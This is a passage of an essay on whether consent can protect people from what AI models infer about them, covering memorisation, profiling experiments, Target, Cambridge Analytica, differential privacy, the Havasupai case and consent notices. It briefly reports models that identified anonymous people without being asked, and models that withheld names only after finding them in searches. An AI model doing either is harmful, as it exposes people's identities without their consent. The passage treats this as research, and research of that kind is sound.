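Wen and Li come closest to isolating what models remember from training. They chose 822 real people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit and had web pages about them. A model then wrote an imaginary interview with each person, leaving out names. With web search, the best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Without it, three open models still identified 15% to 28%, and the names can only have come from training. Memory alone was not enough, since the models also had to recognise which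 remembered person matched a description of someone's work. The people were also unusually well documented. Staab and colleagues cite earlier research which found that memorisation increases with the size of the model and the number of times a passage is repeated in the data. Someone with dozens of web pages about them is therefore more exposed than someone who once typed a fact into a chatbot.

The ChatGPT histories show that a model can infer personal details with little help from memorised training data. Meta's model could often infer where the users lived, though Meta almost certainly never had their private conversations with a competitor's chatbot. Staab and colleagues checked whether their models had memorised the Reddit comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. The evidence from Lermen and colleagues is less clear, because they suspect that most models have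 trained on Hacker News and Reddit. But their system did better when the model reasoned for longer, which suggests that it did not rely on memorised data alone.

If the warehouse employee opts out of training, the next model should not memorize the name of her clinic. Opting out does not affect what an agent can find about her on the web today, and it barely affects what her manager's AI tool can infer about her, because the tool learned to make such inferences from other people's data.

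Ogbogu (2026) argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* that rights to delete personal data therefore come too late. The student essay offers no new evidence, but the experiments support this claim.

### Whether models refuse

A company could train its models to decline requests to profile people, but in 2023 models rarely declined. Staab and colleagues report that models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of these requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Some of Google's refusals were probably reactions to upsetting subjects in the comments.

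Wen and Li tested models with explicit instructions to protect privacy. On interviews that models had been able to identify, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it while searching. Anyone who can read the search log will learn the name, even though the person asking may not.

It is also hard to determine which requests a model should refuse. Chatbots routinely summarise someone's posts or compare two profiles, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could reliably tell when such work is part of an attempt to identify someone. Ko and colleagues found that models can even identify people without being asked. In one set of tests, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the task only called for harmless analysis.

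### From a correct guess to a harm

The experiments measure how often a model correctly guesses someone's age or name, but not how often anyone uses such a guess to refuse them a job, charge them more or show up at their home. This is partly for ethical reasons, since studying these harms in an experiment would require letting them happen.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retail chain that predicted which customers were pregnant from their shopping and sent them offers. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, researchers used inferred profiles to argue with people who did not know they had been profiled. Chen and colleagues analysed the 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information about students. Commenters described distress and doxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them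 to harassment), though much of the complaint was about collecting facts that were already public. The researchers chose the post because it had provoked such a strong reaction, so the comments show that people have reported harm but not how common it is.

Victims may be hard to count. If the manager asks an AI tool about the employee's Mondays and then passes her over for promotion, she sees only that someone else got the job.

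Wrong inferences can also harm people. Kosinski and colleagues point out that merely suggesting that an unmarried woman is pregnant could endanger her in some families. In the ChatGPT study, the women whom the model misclassified as men kept their gender private in a sense, but an advertiser or recruiter who relied on the model would have treated them as men.

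## Can one person's consent cover what is learned from many people's data?

Suppose the warehouse employee gets a consent form that tells her everything, she understands it, and nobody pressures her. Her answer would still cover only her own data, but the tool that guesses why she misses Mondays learned to do so from other people's data. Since at least 2013, legal scholars, philosophers and economists have argued that this is a flaw in individual consent itself, which a better form would not fix.

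### How harmless facts add up

It is hard for people to manage even their own data. Solove (2013) calls the usual legal approach "privacy self-management" in *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento*, the Spanish version of a *Harvard Law Review* article. Under this approach, the law gives people rights to notice, access and consent, then leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks.

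The employee's questions to the chatbot were harmless one by one but revealing together. Solove imagines the same problem on a larger scale, with someone who has handed over 50,000 pieces of data in ten years without being harmed. The next piece is as innocuous as the rest, but a new algorithm combines it with things she revealed years ago and deduces something that harms her. None of her 50,001 decisions was clearly the mistake, since each was reasonable and the algorithm didn't exist when she made most of them. Refusing everything isn't clearly safer either, because, as Solove points out, the deduced fact might help her, for example if it shows that she is at risk of catching a deadly disease.

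Solove stresses that privacy harms accumulate, but each consent form covers only one transaction. Even under this argument, the employee has some control. If she had never asked a chatbot about cheese and nausea, nobody could have combined those questions with information about her Mondays.

### When a few people disclose for everyone

Consent gives people less control when companies can also learn about them from other people's data. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue that even if notices worked and people decided rationally about their own privacy, those decisions would still affect what companies can infer about everyone else. When a few people disclose a trait, companies can infer it about others who share the more visible habits that go with it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority".

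Their main example is how the American retailer Target came to predict pregnancies. A few customers had willingly told the shop they were expecting by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out how these women's purchases differed from other people's, then searched for the same purchases in the records of the remaining customers, who had given the shop no information beyond what they bought.

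Barocas and Nissenbaum add that a refusal loses value as the people who consent more closely resemble the whole population. But women who join a registry may shop differently from women who are hiding a pregnancy, in which case a rule learned from the first group would work less well on the second.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal involved a simpler wrong than the Target case. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) recounts that about 270,000 people downloaded an app through which the political consultancy obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users. A rule against handing over a friend's profile would have protected most of those users, but not Target's customers, because no friend had handed over their data.

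### A worked example

In this invented example, 5% of workers have a certain illness. A representative group of 2,000 workers tell a company whether they have it and let the company analyse their attendance and messages. The company finds a pattern of short Monday absences and vague excuses in 76% of the people with the illness and 4% of those without it.

| | Pattern | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
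| Has the illness | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 76 | 1,824 | 1,900 |
| Total | 152 | 1,848 | 2,000 |

The employee is not one of the 2,000 and has told nobody about her health. Before anyone looks at her attendance, the best estimate of her chance of having the illness is 5%. Her record then turns out to show the pattern. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives

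P(illness | pattern) = (0.76 × 0.05) / (0.76 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95) = 0.038 / 0.076 = 0.5

Her estimated chance of being ill has risen from one in twenty to one in two. The table gives the same answer, since 76 of the 152 people with the pattern are ill. For a worker without the pattern, the chance falls to 24 in 1,848, or 1.3%. The company has therefore learned something about the health of everyone whose attendance it can see.

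Suppose one of the hundred ill people withdraws before the analysis. If she showed the pattern, the share of ill people who show it falls from 76% to 75.8% (75 of 99), and the employee's chance falls from 50% to 49.7%. If she didn't, the share rises to 76.8% (76 of 99), and the employee's chance stays at 50%. One refusal therefore protects nobody from the inference, including the person who refuses, because her own attendance record hasn't changed.

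Refusals can together limit what the company learns, but only if a great many people refuse. Suppose nine in ten of the group refuse at random, leaving ten people with the illness. The company would very probably find the pattern in at least five of them. If it already knew the 4% figure, it would then estimate the employee's chance of having the illness at between 40% and 57%, which is less precise but still far above 5%.

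Whether one person consents matters much more in a small group. If only three people with a rare disease have disclosed it, losing one person's data could ruin the analysis. A DNA test can also reveal something about the customer's sister, however many other people take the test.

### What one sale does to other people's privacy

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from users who resemble one another, so each sale also reveals something about people who haven't sold theirs.

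A simplified version with two users shows how this can go wrong. Suppose full knowledge of either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 0.5 and the second values hers at 3. Their characteristics have a correlation of 0.9, so the first user's data account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in what the platform wants to know about the second. The first user sells her data for slightly more than 0.5. The platform learns about both users and gains 1.81. The second user loses 81% of the value of her privacy, or 2.43, and receives no payment. Across all three, the losses exceed the gains by 1.12, even though the platform and the first user both benefit from the sale.

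The second user can still keep the remaining 19% to herself. But someone who cared less about privacy might sell that 19% for very little, because the rest of their information has already been revealed. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this lowers the price of data and leads people to share too much. The low price partly reflects what others have already given away, so it doesn't prove that people don't value their privacy.

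Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, find that companies collect too much data even in a model where they need consent and consumers fully understand the consequences. Unread consent forms therefore cannot explain the result. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows how large the effect is in practice. People may also share too little data when sharing benefits others, as when one patient's data help doctors treat another.

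### Relations between people

Viljoen accepts that these externalities exist but thinks the term misdescribes the data business. A factory would eliminate its smoke if it could do so for free, but a data company would keep its ability to learn about one person from another's data, because that ability is much of what makes the data valuable.

Salomé Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company collecting their data "vertical". "Horizontal" relations connect people who are grouped together by their data, even if they have never met. Privacy law mostly deals with the vertical relation.

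Viljoen's main example starts from a real project in which the FBI gave 19 companies and academic groups access to images of prisoners' tattoos so they could develop recognition software. She then imagines a company selling police a tool that identifies gang tattoos. In one version, the company trains the tool on photographs of Adam, a prisoner who had no real choice. A right to refuse would probably protect both Adam and Ben, a stranger with the same tattoo. In another version, Adam has left his gang, regrets joining it, and uploads the pictures to a site for tattoo enthusiasts, labeling them as gang tattoos because he hopes to help identify other members. The company trains its tool on these pictures, and police use it to detain Ben. Adam consents freely and approves of the purpose, but his consent does not protect Ben.

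LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* gives the example of someone who gives Google "gold standard consent", perhaps even for a wage. Her data link her to groups such as women, millennials and cat lovers, and companies can use what they learn from her to act on other people in those groups.

The risks may also fall unequally. US immigration agencies bought phone location data that the company Venntel had gathered through ordinary apps, including games and weather apps. Viljoen observes that the apps tracked millions of people, but the danger of arrest fell on undocumented immigrants. Better consent requests to each phone user would not have changed who faced that danger.

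The example shows that someone has to weigh Ben's interest against other people's, and an agreement between Adam and a tattoo site doesn't do that. Ben's interest shouldn't necessarily prevail, since he may be a gang member and detaining him may prevent a murder.

### Guessing about one person from a population

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff goes further and treats some predictions as privacy violations in themselves. In *Predictive privacy* (2023), he distinguishes them from two older threats: intrusion, which means stealing confidential data, and re-identification, as when Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical record in hospital data that the state had released without names in the 1990s.

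A company can predict things about people without stealing data or re-identifying anyone. The company in the worked example could delete all 2,000 names, and its estimate for the employee would still be 50%. Anonymity protects the people who supplied the data, and Mühlhoff notes that companies promise it to make those people less reluctant to consent. In his view, a user who agrees is deciding on behalf of many other people.

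He says that predicting personal information about someone violates their predictive privacy if it is done without their knowledge or against their will, and in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. He also describes a "prediction gap" between a statistic about a population and a bet on one individual. The 50% in the example describes people with a certain attendance pattern and doesn't establish whether the employee is ill.

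The hardest part of Mühlhoff's account to accept is his view that greater accuracy would not make the bet legitimate. Most patients would want their doctors to bet on them, and his definition does not cover a doctor whose patient has asked for a diagnosis. But a bank that secretly but accurately predicts who will default on a loan seems to act wrongly on his account, and many people would defend it. Mühlhoff acknowledges that bank advisers and recruiters made such guesses long before AI. He thinks the new danger is that a few organisations can now make them about millions of people at almost no extra cost.

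### What differential privacy promises

Mühlhoff lists differential privacy as a protection against re-identification, not prediction. Its definition shows why. Heffetz and Ligett, in *Privacy and Data Based Research*, explain the central idea as making sure that adding or removing one person has almost no effect on what anyone publishes from the data. Dwork and Roth, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard mathematical treatment. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if

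Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and for every set of possible results S. The number ε limits how much that person can matter. If ε is 0, the results can't depend on the data at all, which is perfectly private and useless. If ε is 0.5, adding or removing her data can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.65. Suppose an insurer bases its decision only on the published results, and would have had a 10% chance of raising her premium if she had stayed out of the study. Taking part could raise that chance to 16.5% at most.

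The usual way to do this is to add random noise. In the table of 2,000 workers, adding or removing one person changes one of the four inner counts by one. With ε at 0.5, a standard method would add noise with an average size of two to each count, so a 76 might come out as 74 or 78. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

Noise of that size would leave the employee's estimated chance at roughly 49% to 51%. The method is meant to preserve patterns that don't depend on any one person. A developer can apply the same principle to training by limiting how far one person's text can move the model's parameters and adding noise to each step. That would help stop the model from memorising the employee's email, but the model could still learn from thousands of other people what Monday absences suggest.

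The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explains this limit with a story about a smoker called Mary (Dwork 2011). A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premium. The premium rises whether or not Mary's data are in the study, so the harm comes from the finding and not from her taking part. The finding also helps her by prompting her to join a programme to stop smoking.

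A useful study generally can't guarantee that an analyst will know no more about a person after it than before. Encryption can offer something like this guarantee because the intended reader of a message and the eavesdropper, who should learn nothing, are different people. In data analysis, Dwork points out, the person who is meant to learn from the data is also the possible adversary. *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*, a keynote presentation, gives the example of an insurer that already knows Alice smokes. The insurer learns something about Alice from any study linking smoking to lung cancer, and preventing this would mean preventing anyone from learning about smokers from the study.

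Differential privacy makes it safer for a person to let a study use her data, because her participation hardly changes the results. For the same reason, refusing does almost nothing to protect her from what the study finds.

### The Havasupai blood samples

Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. Many donors understood that the research was about diabetes, but researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration to the Americas. Amy Harmon's *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA* (2010), in the *New York Times*, reports that the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and return the samples.

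The research on the history of migration plainly breached the consent, because the form covered research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. The schizophrenia research is harder to classify, because it fits the wording of the form but not what many donors believed they had agreed to. The geneticist in charge maintained that the consent was broad. The case was settled, so no court decided whose understanding should count.

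The case also involved group harm that a better form would not have prevented. Findings about inbreeding or schizophrenia can stigmatise every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood. The migration research suggested that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, which contradicted its account that they originated in the canyon. A tribal leader described that origin as the basis of the tribe's sovereign rights.

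If every donor had understood and signed a form listing all of these studies, there would have been no breach, but the findings would still have described members who refused as accurately as those who agreed. The tribe at least had a government that could object and sue. People whose only connection is that they miss Mondays have no such body, and most don't know they are a group.

### Is anyone wronged by what others disclose?

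Nobody owns a correlation found in many people's data. A smoker would have a weak case for suppressing the link between smoking and cancer to keep her insurance premium down, because the finding might save other people's lives. The women on Target's baby registry also did nothing wrong by telling the store they were pregnant.

This defence of learning general facts is strongest when the people affected can use those facts too. Mary can stop smoking, but the employee can do nothing with the rule about Mondays if only her manager and the company selling the tool know that it exists. The defence is also harder to apply to the Havasupai case, where members objected to some of the findings regardless of how anyone later used them.

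All knowledge affects third parties. Someone who learns from a pregnant friend which cheeses to avoid may infer that the next person who refuses them is pregnant. Memoirs and court testimony reveal a lot about people who never agreed to be discussed. If everyone affected had to consent, one healthy worker could block a study that might help a hundred sick ones. That is a good reason not to require unanimous consent, but it doesn't make Adam's agreement count as Ben's. Scale also matters, because a friend draws one conclusion, while a company may collect data in order to draw the same one about millions of people.

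Most of these critics would keep consent. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, calls it "troubling yet also necessary", partly because some people want to trade their data for discounts and should have some freedom to do so. He quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". However, one person can't give that permission on behalf of others.

Barocas and Nissenbaum compare data collection with medicine, where experts judge whether a procedure is worth its risks before a patient sees the consent form. Consent is one of several safeguards in medicine, but in data collection it has often been the only one. On this view, consent is necessary but not sufficient. The employee's refusal can still keep her email out of a training set, which protects her from a model memorising it and respects her wishes about her own words. Consent may not be necessary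 for every use, however. Solove accepts in a 2013 article that the social value of some research could justify proceeding without individual consent.

Another reply is that the fault lies in misusing the estimate. The 50% estimate that leads a manager to pass the employee over could also lead a company doctor to offer her a test. A ban on using such estimates in promotion decisions would protect her no matter whose data the tool had learned from, and would leave the doctor free to help. This reply is persuasive for general-purpose models, because a chatbot uses much the same knowledge to word a sick-leave email tactfully as it does to guess what the email leaves out. It is hard to see how a developer could remove one ability and keep the other.

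The reply is weaker for a tool like Target's pregnancy score, whose whole purpose was to pick out pregnant customers. Mühlhoff wants protection to begin before anyone misuses a model, because a finished model is so easy to apply that people would otherwise depend on its owner's good intentions. A ban on misuse is also hard to enforce when the people it protects, like the employee, can't find out what anyone asked the tool.

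## Can disclosure convey the risk of inference?

One person can't consent for others, but a company could warn her about what models may infer. None of the six chatbot companies that King and colleagues examined seems to do this. Whether such a warning would help depends on how well people can judge the risk and how they react when they are shown it. Researchers have tested both, though mostly with short texts or small groups.

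### Guessing what a text gives away

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can tell what a model could infer from a few words. (This is a different team from the one that simulated mental health conversations.) They used 32 short comments from a synthetic dataset that lists facts about each comment's imaginary author. Each comment gave away only one of eight attributes (age, sex, location, place of birth, education, income, occupation or relationship status), with four comments for each attribute.

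The 240 participants, all living in the US, each saw four comments. For every comment, they rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

A participant's score was the share of the four correct attributes that they rated likely or very likely. Someone who picked ratings at random would choose one of those two 40% of the time, so guessing gives an average score of 0.40. Participants averaged 0.48. Of the participants, 8% found all four attributes and 14% found none, compared with about 3% and 13% from guessing alone.

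This score ignores false alarms, so a participant who rated every attribute as likely would get a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a weighted score, with half the credit for identifying the correct attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, again compared with 0.40 for guessing. But that baseline assumes guessers choose the middle rating a fifth of the time, and the middle rating always counts as wrong. Someone who rated every attribute "unlikely" without reading anything would score 0.50, so the comparison with 0.40 makes participants' performance look better than it was.

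The risks people noticed also differed from the inferences models make well. Participants did best on location, which 67% spotted, and worst on occupation, which 21% spotted, although GPT-4 correctly inferred the occupations of 72% of the Reddit users in the study by Staab and colleagues. At most half noticed when a comment revealed its author's sex, which models infer correctly almost every time. Participants who used chatbots daily did no better than those who rarely used them.

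Some of the dataset's answers are debatable. For example, it treats "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" as a sign that the author is single, which a reader could reasonably miss. The low scores therefore partly reflect weak clues.

The researchers then revealed the correct attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded half the time on the same task, and a tool designed to remove personal details succeeded at most 24% of the time. One comment said that an MBA had opened doors in the author's career and personal life. A participant who changed "MBA" to "my degree" hid the author's education, but another deleted "career-wise" and kept "MBA", so the model could still infer it. These participants knew which fact was at risk, which a consent form could not tell them in advance.

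The experiment covers an easy version of the problem. Participants judged single comments by imaginary people, and they knew they were looking for inferences. They did not have to judge what years of their own messages might reveal, or what a company could learn by training on those messages.

### Showing people inferences about themselves

A company could show people examples of what can be inferred from their own data, instead of warning them about inference in general. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that does this with a person's exported ChatGPT history. It extracts facts from the messages, uses them to draw conclusions the person never stated, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it.

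Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their results for about 15 minutes. Each then chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added six it rated as highly sensitive. One person had only eleven to rate, so the participants rated 215 in total.

Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate and gave them an average comfort rating of 3.97 out of 5. On a questionnaire about their mood, they averaged 4.33 out of 5 for "interested" and only 1.67 for "upset". One compared the results to a journal. However, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. After reading an inference about how she had coped with caregiving and coursework, one woman was startled by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

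People were much more comfortable with intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them (an average rating of 3.17) than with those that did (1.74). A warning might therefore make people more comfortable just by making inferences less surprising, even if the company used them in the same way.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if third-party tools used it when acting on the person's behalf. (One participant had to ask what "third-party tools" meant.)

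These results are good evidence that a concrete display can inform people. Participants could say which inferences were wrong, which were too private, and who should not have them. A single training switch gives them no way to act on those distinctions. The results also undermine the assumption that people would object if they understood what a model could infer. Most participants saw this and were fairly content. Consent exists partly so that people can accept risks others would refuse, so their comfort doesn't show that the display failed.

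However, the sample was small, and the participants were very familiar with AI. People who dread this kind of analysis are also less likely to upload their chat history to a research tool. And reading an inference in a private study app is different from learning that a manager has read it.

People may react differently to data from their phones. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, 465 people shared some or all of their contacts, calendar, location and up to ten photos, then saw what a system inferred from that data. Seeing the inferences significantly changed how much data they said they would share in future. The researchers recommend that phones repeatedly warn people that sharing a photo also shares whatever someone can infer from it.

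A personal display has a drawback, because a company has to make the inferences before it can show them. To show the warehouse employee that her questions about cheese and nausea suggest a pregnancy, the chatbot company would have to infer this and put it on a screen that someone else might see.

### Explaining differential privacy

Differential privacy limits one risk of pooling data, and researchers have spent years trying to explain that risk to the public. In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work, and condensed them into six. They then asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary with a pay transparency campaign or their medical records with a research charity. Most saw one of the six descriptions, and a control group saw none.

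The descriptions of differential privacy made people expect more protection, but did not make them more willing to share their data. Some of the added expectations were wrong. In the "local" form of differential privacy, a person's own device adds noise before sending the data. In the "central" form, the organisation holds the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks in can find everyone's salary. None of the descriptions distinguished between the two. People who read that individuals "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" had 2.6 times the odds of believing that a hacker could not learn their information.

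Only one of the six descriptions hinted at what pooled data can reveal. It said that "distributional information may be disclosive", meaning that patterns in the data as a whole can reveal things about people. Few readers would gather from this that a study might reveal something about them even if they did not take part.

In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) gave people actual odds. Their 963 participants imagined being an employee whose company asks whether she feels supported by her manager. She wants to answer no but fears retaliation. The company will add noise to the number of "no" answers before showing it to the manager.

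In the worst case, the manager knows that everyone else will answer yes. The true count is then 1 if she answers and 0 if she stays out, and the manager will suspect her if the noisy count is above 0.5. With a standard kind of noise, the chance of this is

½e^(−ε/2) if she stays out, and 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) if she answers.

With ε at 0.5, the manager would suspect her in 39 of 100 possible reports if she stayed out and in 61 if she answered. With ε at 4, which gives much weaker protection, the numbers are 7 and 93.

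Some participants read these odds as text, and some also saw them as rows of icons. Others saw five sample reports for each choice, in which counts could be fractions or negative numbers because of the noise. On a two-question test of the risk, people who read the odds as text scored 0.57 points higher than those who saw sample reports, and people who also saw icons scored 0.71 points higher than the sample-report group. But the sample reports made people the most willing to share, with odds of sharing about three times those of people who had no privacy protection.

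The explanation that people understood least therefore got the most agreement. A company that chose between consent notices by counting clicks on "I agree" would have picked it. More encouragingly, people in the experiment became less willing to share as the protection weakened. They can respond sensibly to a privacy risk if someone can calculate it and put it in concrete terms.

Checking that people have understood also seems to matter. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) reports experiments in which a promise of differential privacy did make people more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues think their own result probably differed because of the methods, since the earlier researchers excluded people who misunderstood the description twice. Companies do not exclude customers for misunderstanding. Xiong, Wu and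 Wang (2022), in *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*, tested illustrations with 595 people and found that those who understood well enough wanted strong protection when the use was commercial.

All this work concerns what someone might learn about a person from the data she contributed, and it includes no tested way to explain what someone might learn about her from other people's data.

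### Privacy labels

A privacy label summarises data practices in a short standard format, like the nutrition table on food packaging. Apple, for example, requires developers to state which types of data an app collects, how they use it, and whether they link it to a person's identity. According to *PrivacyAkinator* (2026), earlier studies found that developers need time and expertise to complete these labels, and that the vague terms can confuse them. According to the paper on smartphone data, neither Apple nor Google can check what happens on a developer's servers.

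*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that labels had influenced which smart home devices people were willing to buy, but there is little comparable evidence for chatbots. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American users and found that information about privacy or security had rarely affected which tool they chose. Fourteen had chosen mainly by popularity, and ten of those took popularity as a sign of better protection. One participant felt fairly safe with tools as big as ChatGPT because any problem would affect all the other users as well, even though that would make it a group harm.

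The same participants wanted independent evaluations, which a label could report. In *Models Matter* (2024), people praised simple labels for differential privacy as clear, but most still asked how the protection worked, and some thought the red and green should be swapped. The experts in *We Need a Standard* (2025) agreed that such a label should include ε, a number most people can't interpret without an explanation like those Nanayakkara and colleagues tested. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) points out that the people who contribute data usually have the least control over the system, so a label may inform them about settings they can't change.

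A label could have a row for inferences. An advertising company could fill it in fairly easily by listing the traits it predicts. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle because its customers decide what to infer, so an accurate entry would have to cover more or less anything they ask about.

### The scope problem

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can consent to the use of their data for training but cannot meaningfully consent to everything the model might later produce. They call this the "scope problem". Both work at Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool.

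People can't consent to scraping they don't know about, and even those who do know can't foresee the results. An actor might record her voice for audiobooks, and a model trained on the recordings could later make the same voice endorse a politician. Pistilli and Trevelin add that notices usually cover the data a company collects about people but not the data it generates about them. Target's customers knew the store recorded their purchases, but they had no reason to expect it to infer a pregnancy from unscented products and cotton balls.

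The argument is convincing about particular outputs, but consent has never required a list of every consequence. The actor can't review every sentence her synthetic voice might speak, but she can understand that software will be able to make it say anything. Knowing this may be enough for her to refuse or to demand a contract with limits.

Inference is harder to describe in a way that helps someone decide. The warning "Someone may infer something about you" is true of every chatbot and most shops, so it gives the employee no reason to choose one over another. Refusing also protects the actor, because a model needs recordings of her voice to imitate it well, whereas it can learn what Monday absences suggest without the employee's messages.

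Pistilli and Trevelin also describe a "temporality problem", in which people consent at one moment but the use of their data has no clear end. Part of the problem is that unlearning is difficult. Another part is that companies using someone else's model often have no access to its original training data, so they can't find the people in it and ask for their consent again.

### Four obstacles to informed agreement

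These studies, together with those on consent forms, suggest four obstacles. People don't read the disclosure, they can't estimate the risk, nobody knows at the time of consent what will later be inferred, and refusing would not prevent those inferences. Better disclosure would help with some of these much more than others.

Better design can get more people to read consent forms. Interactive forms and consent chatbots have improved comprehension, though they slow people down. A company could use them at sign-up if it were willing to lose some impatient customers.

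Better disclosure can also help people estimate the risk, up to a point. Showing people what can be inferred from their own chats would probably teach them more than a general warning, and odds work better than vague reassurance. But Nanayakkara and colleagues could calculate odds only because they had specified the noise, the manager's prior knowledge and the one fact at stake. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that someone will infer the employee's pregnancy and act on it. Research might eventually provide rough figures. Until then, a company can show what a model can infer, but not how likely the employee is to be harmed as a result.

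Inferences that no one can yet predict are harder to address. No notice in 2015 could have told Reddit users what GPT-4 would be able to infer from their comments in 2023. A company can admit this uncertainty, promise not to use the data for certain purposes, and ask again when its plans change. Asking again works for data the company has not yet used, but once it has trained a model on someone's conversations, a new request gives that person a choice only about later models.

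Disclosure can't make an employee's refusal effective, because it changes only what she believes about her choice. Nanayakkara and colleagues compared taking part with staying out, since people can rarely stop a whole data collection. For the Monday absences in the worked example, the same comparison would show about a 50 in 100 chance of illness whether the employee agreed or refused.

A reader who understood this might reasonably decide not to bother refusing. One participant in the manager experiment reasoned that taking part raised the odds only slightly, so they might as well give their opinion. If many people reasoned this way about AI training, accurate disclosure would add to the training data and could improve the inferences. The employee would still have a reason to refuse if she wanted to keep a model from memorising her email, so a notice would have to explain the risks of inference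 and memorisation separately.

### The comparison with medicine

One reply is that people already consent to unknown risks in medicine. They join the first human trials of a drug when nobody knows its side effects. The Common Rule has researchers state, where relevant, that a treatment may involve risks nobody can yet foresee. If trial participants can consent to such risks, chatbot users should be able to consent to unknown inferences.

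Pistilli and Trevelin contrast AI with medicine, where a patient agrees to a specific procedure with known risks, performed by identifiable people within a set time. That describes a routine operation better than an early drug trial, where people consent even though some risks are unknown. The contrast therefore only partly holds, because uncertainty about the outcome does not by itself make consent impossible.

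But a patient who declines a trial drug avoids all of its side effects, whereas the employee cannot avoid the inferences by declining. Trial staff also watch for harm and can stop the trial and warn everyone taking the drug, which is a large part of why it is reasonable to accept an unknown risk in a trial. If a manager passes the employee over for promotion because of an inference, the employee may never know, and the AI company has no harm to record.

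Research on medical records is a closer comparison, since a study's findings apply to a patient like Mary the smoker even if she keeps her file out of the study.

### What an honest notice could include

A chatbot company could write a short notice that is honest about all this. It might look like the following invented example.

> We would like to train future models on your chats. If you agree, a model may learn from what you type. It could repeat some of it to a stranger, although we try to prevent this. You can change your mind about future training, but we can't remove what a model has already learned. People can use our models to guess things that others have not told them, such as whether someone is ill, pregnant or short of money. The guesses are often right and sometimes wrong. We don't know how often anyone acts on them, or what our next models will be able to guess. If you refuse,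 you can keep using the chatbot and we will not train on your chats. People will still be able to use our models to guess things about you, because the models also learn from other people.

The notice has 147 words and takes about 37 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That is longer than the average of 26 seconds people spent on the forms in the open-data study. Nobody has tested whether people would understand the notice.

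The consent form covers memorisation, inference and the limits of withdrawal in plain language, and it gives the employee a real choice about the use of her own words. But it can't give her a probability of harm, because no one has measured it. It also can't name everyone who might make the inferences, because the company can't list every manager or insurer who will ever use its models, even though it can list the firms that receive its users' chats. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues cared a great deal about who would use an inference.

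The company could make the notice more vivid with an example, explaining that a sick-leave email and a question about cheese may together suggest a pregnancy. But the employee might then avoid mentioning cheese and feel safe, much as some participants in Wang and colleagues' study removed a harmless word and left the clue.

Companies have little commercial reason to publish the paragraph about guesses, because it might put users off. The paragraph about refusal could suit them better, since it suggests that refusing achieves little. Only users would see either paragraph, so a colleague who has never opened a chatbot would get no notice, even though the manager can paste her emails into the same tool.

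## Does the law require consent for AI training?

A company that trains AI on Europeans' personal data doesn't have to ask for their consent. It needs a legal ground for using the data, but consent is only one option, and developers often choose another. In the United States, federal law focuses mainly on whether companies keep their promises about data. Singapore's law requires consent by default but makes large exceptions.

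### The six grounds in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 6 sets out six legal bases for processing personal data, none of which ranks above the others. An organisation may process the data if the person consents, or if the processing is necessary for a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interests.

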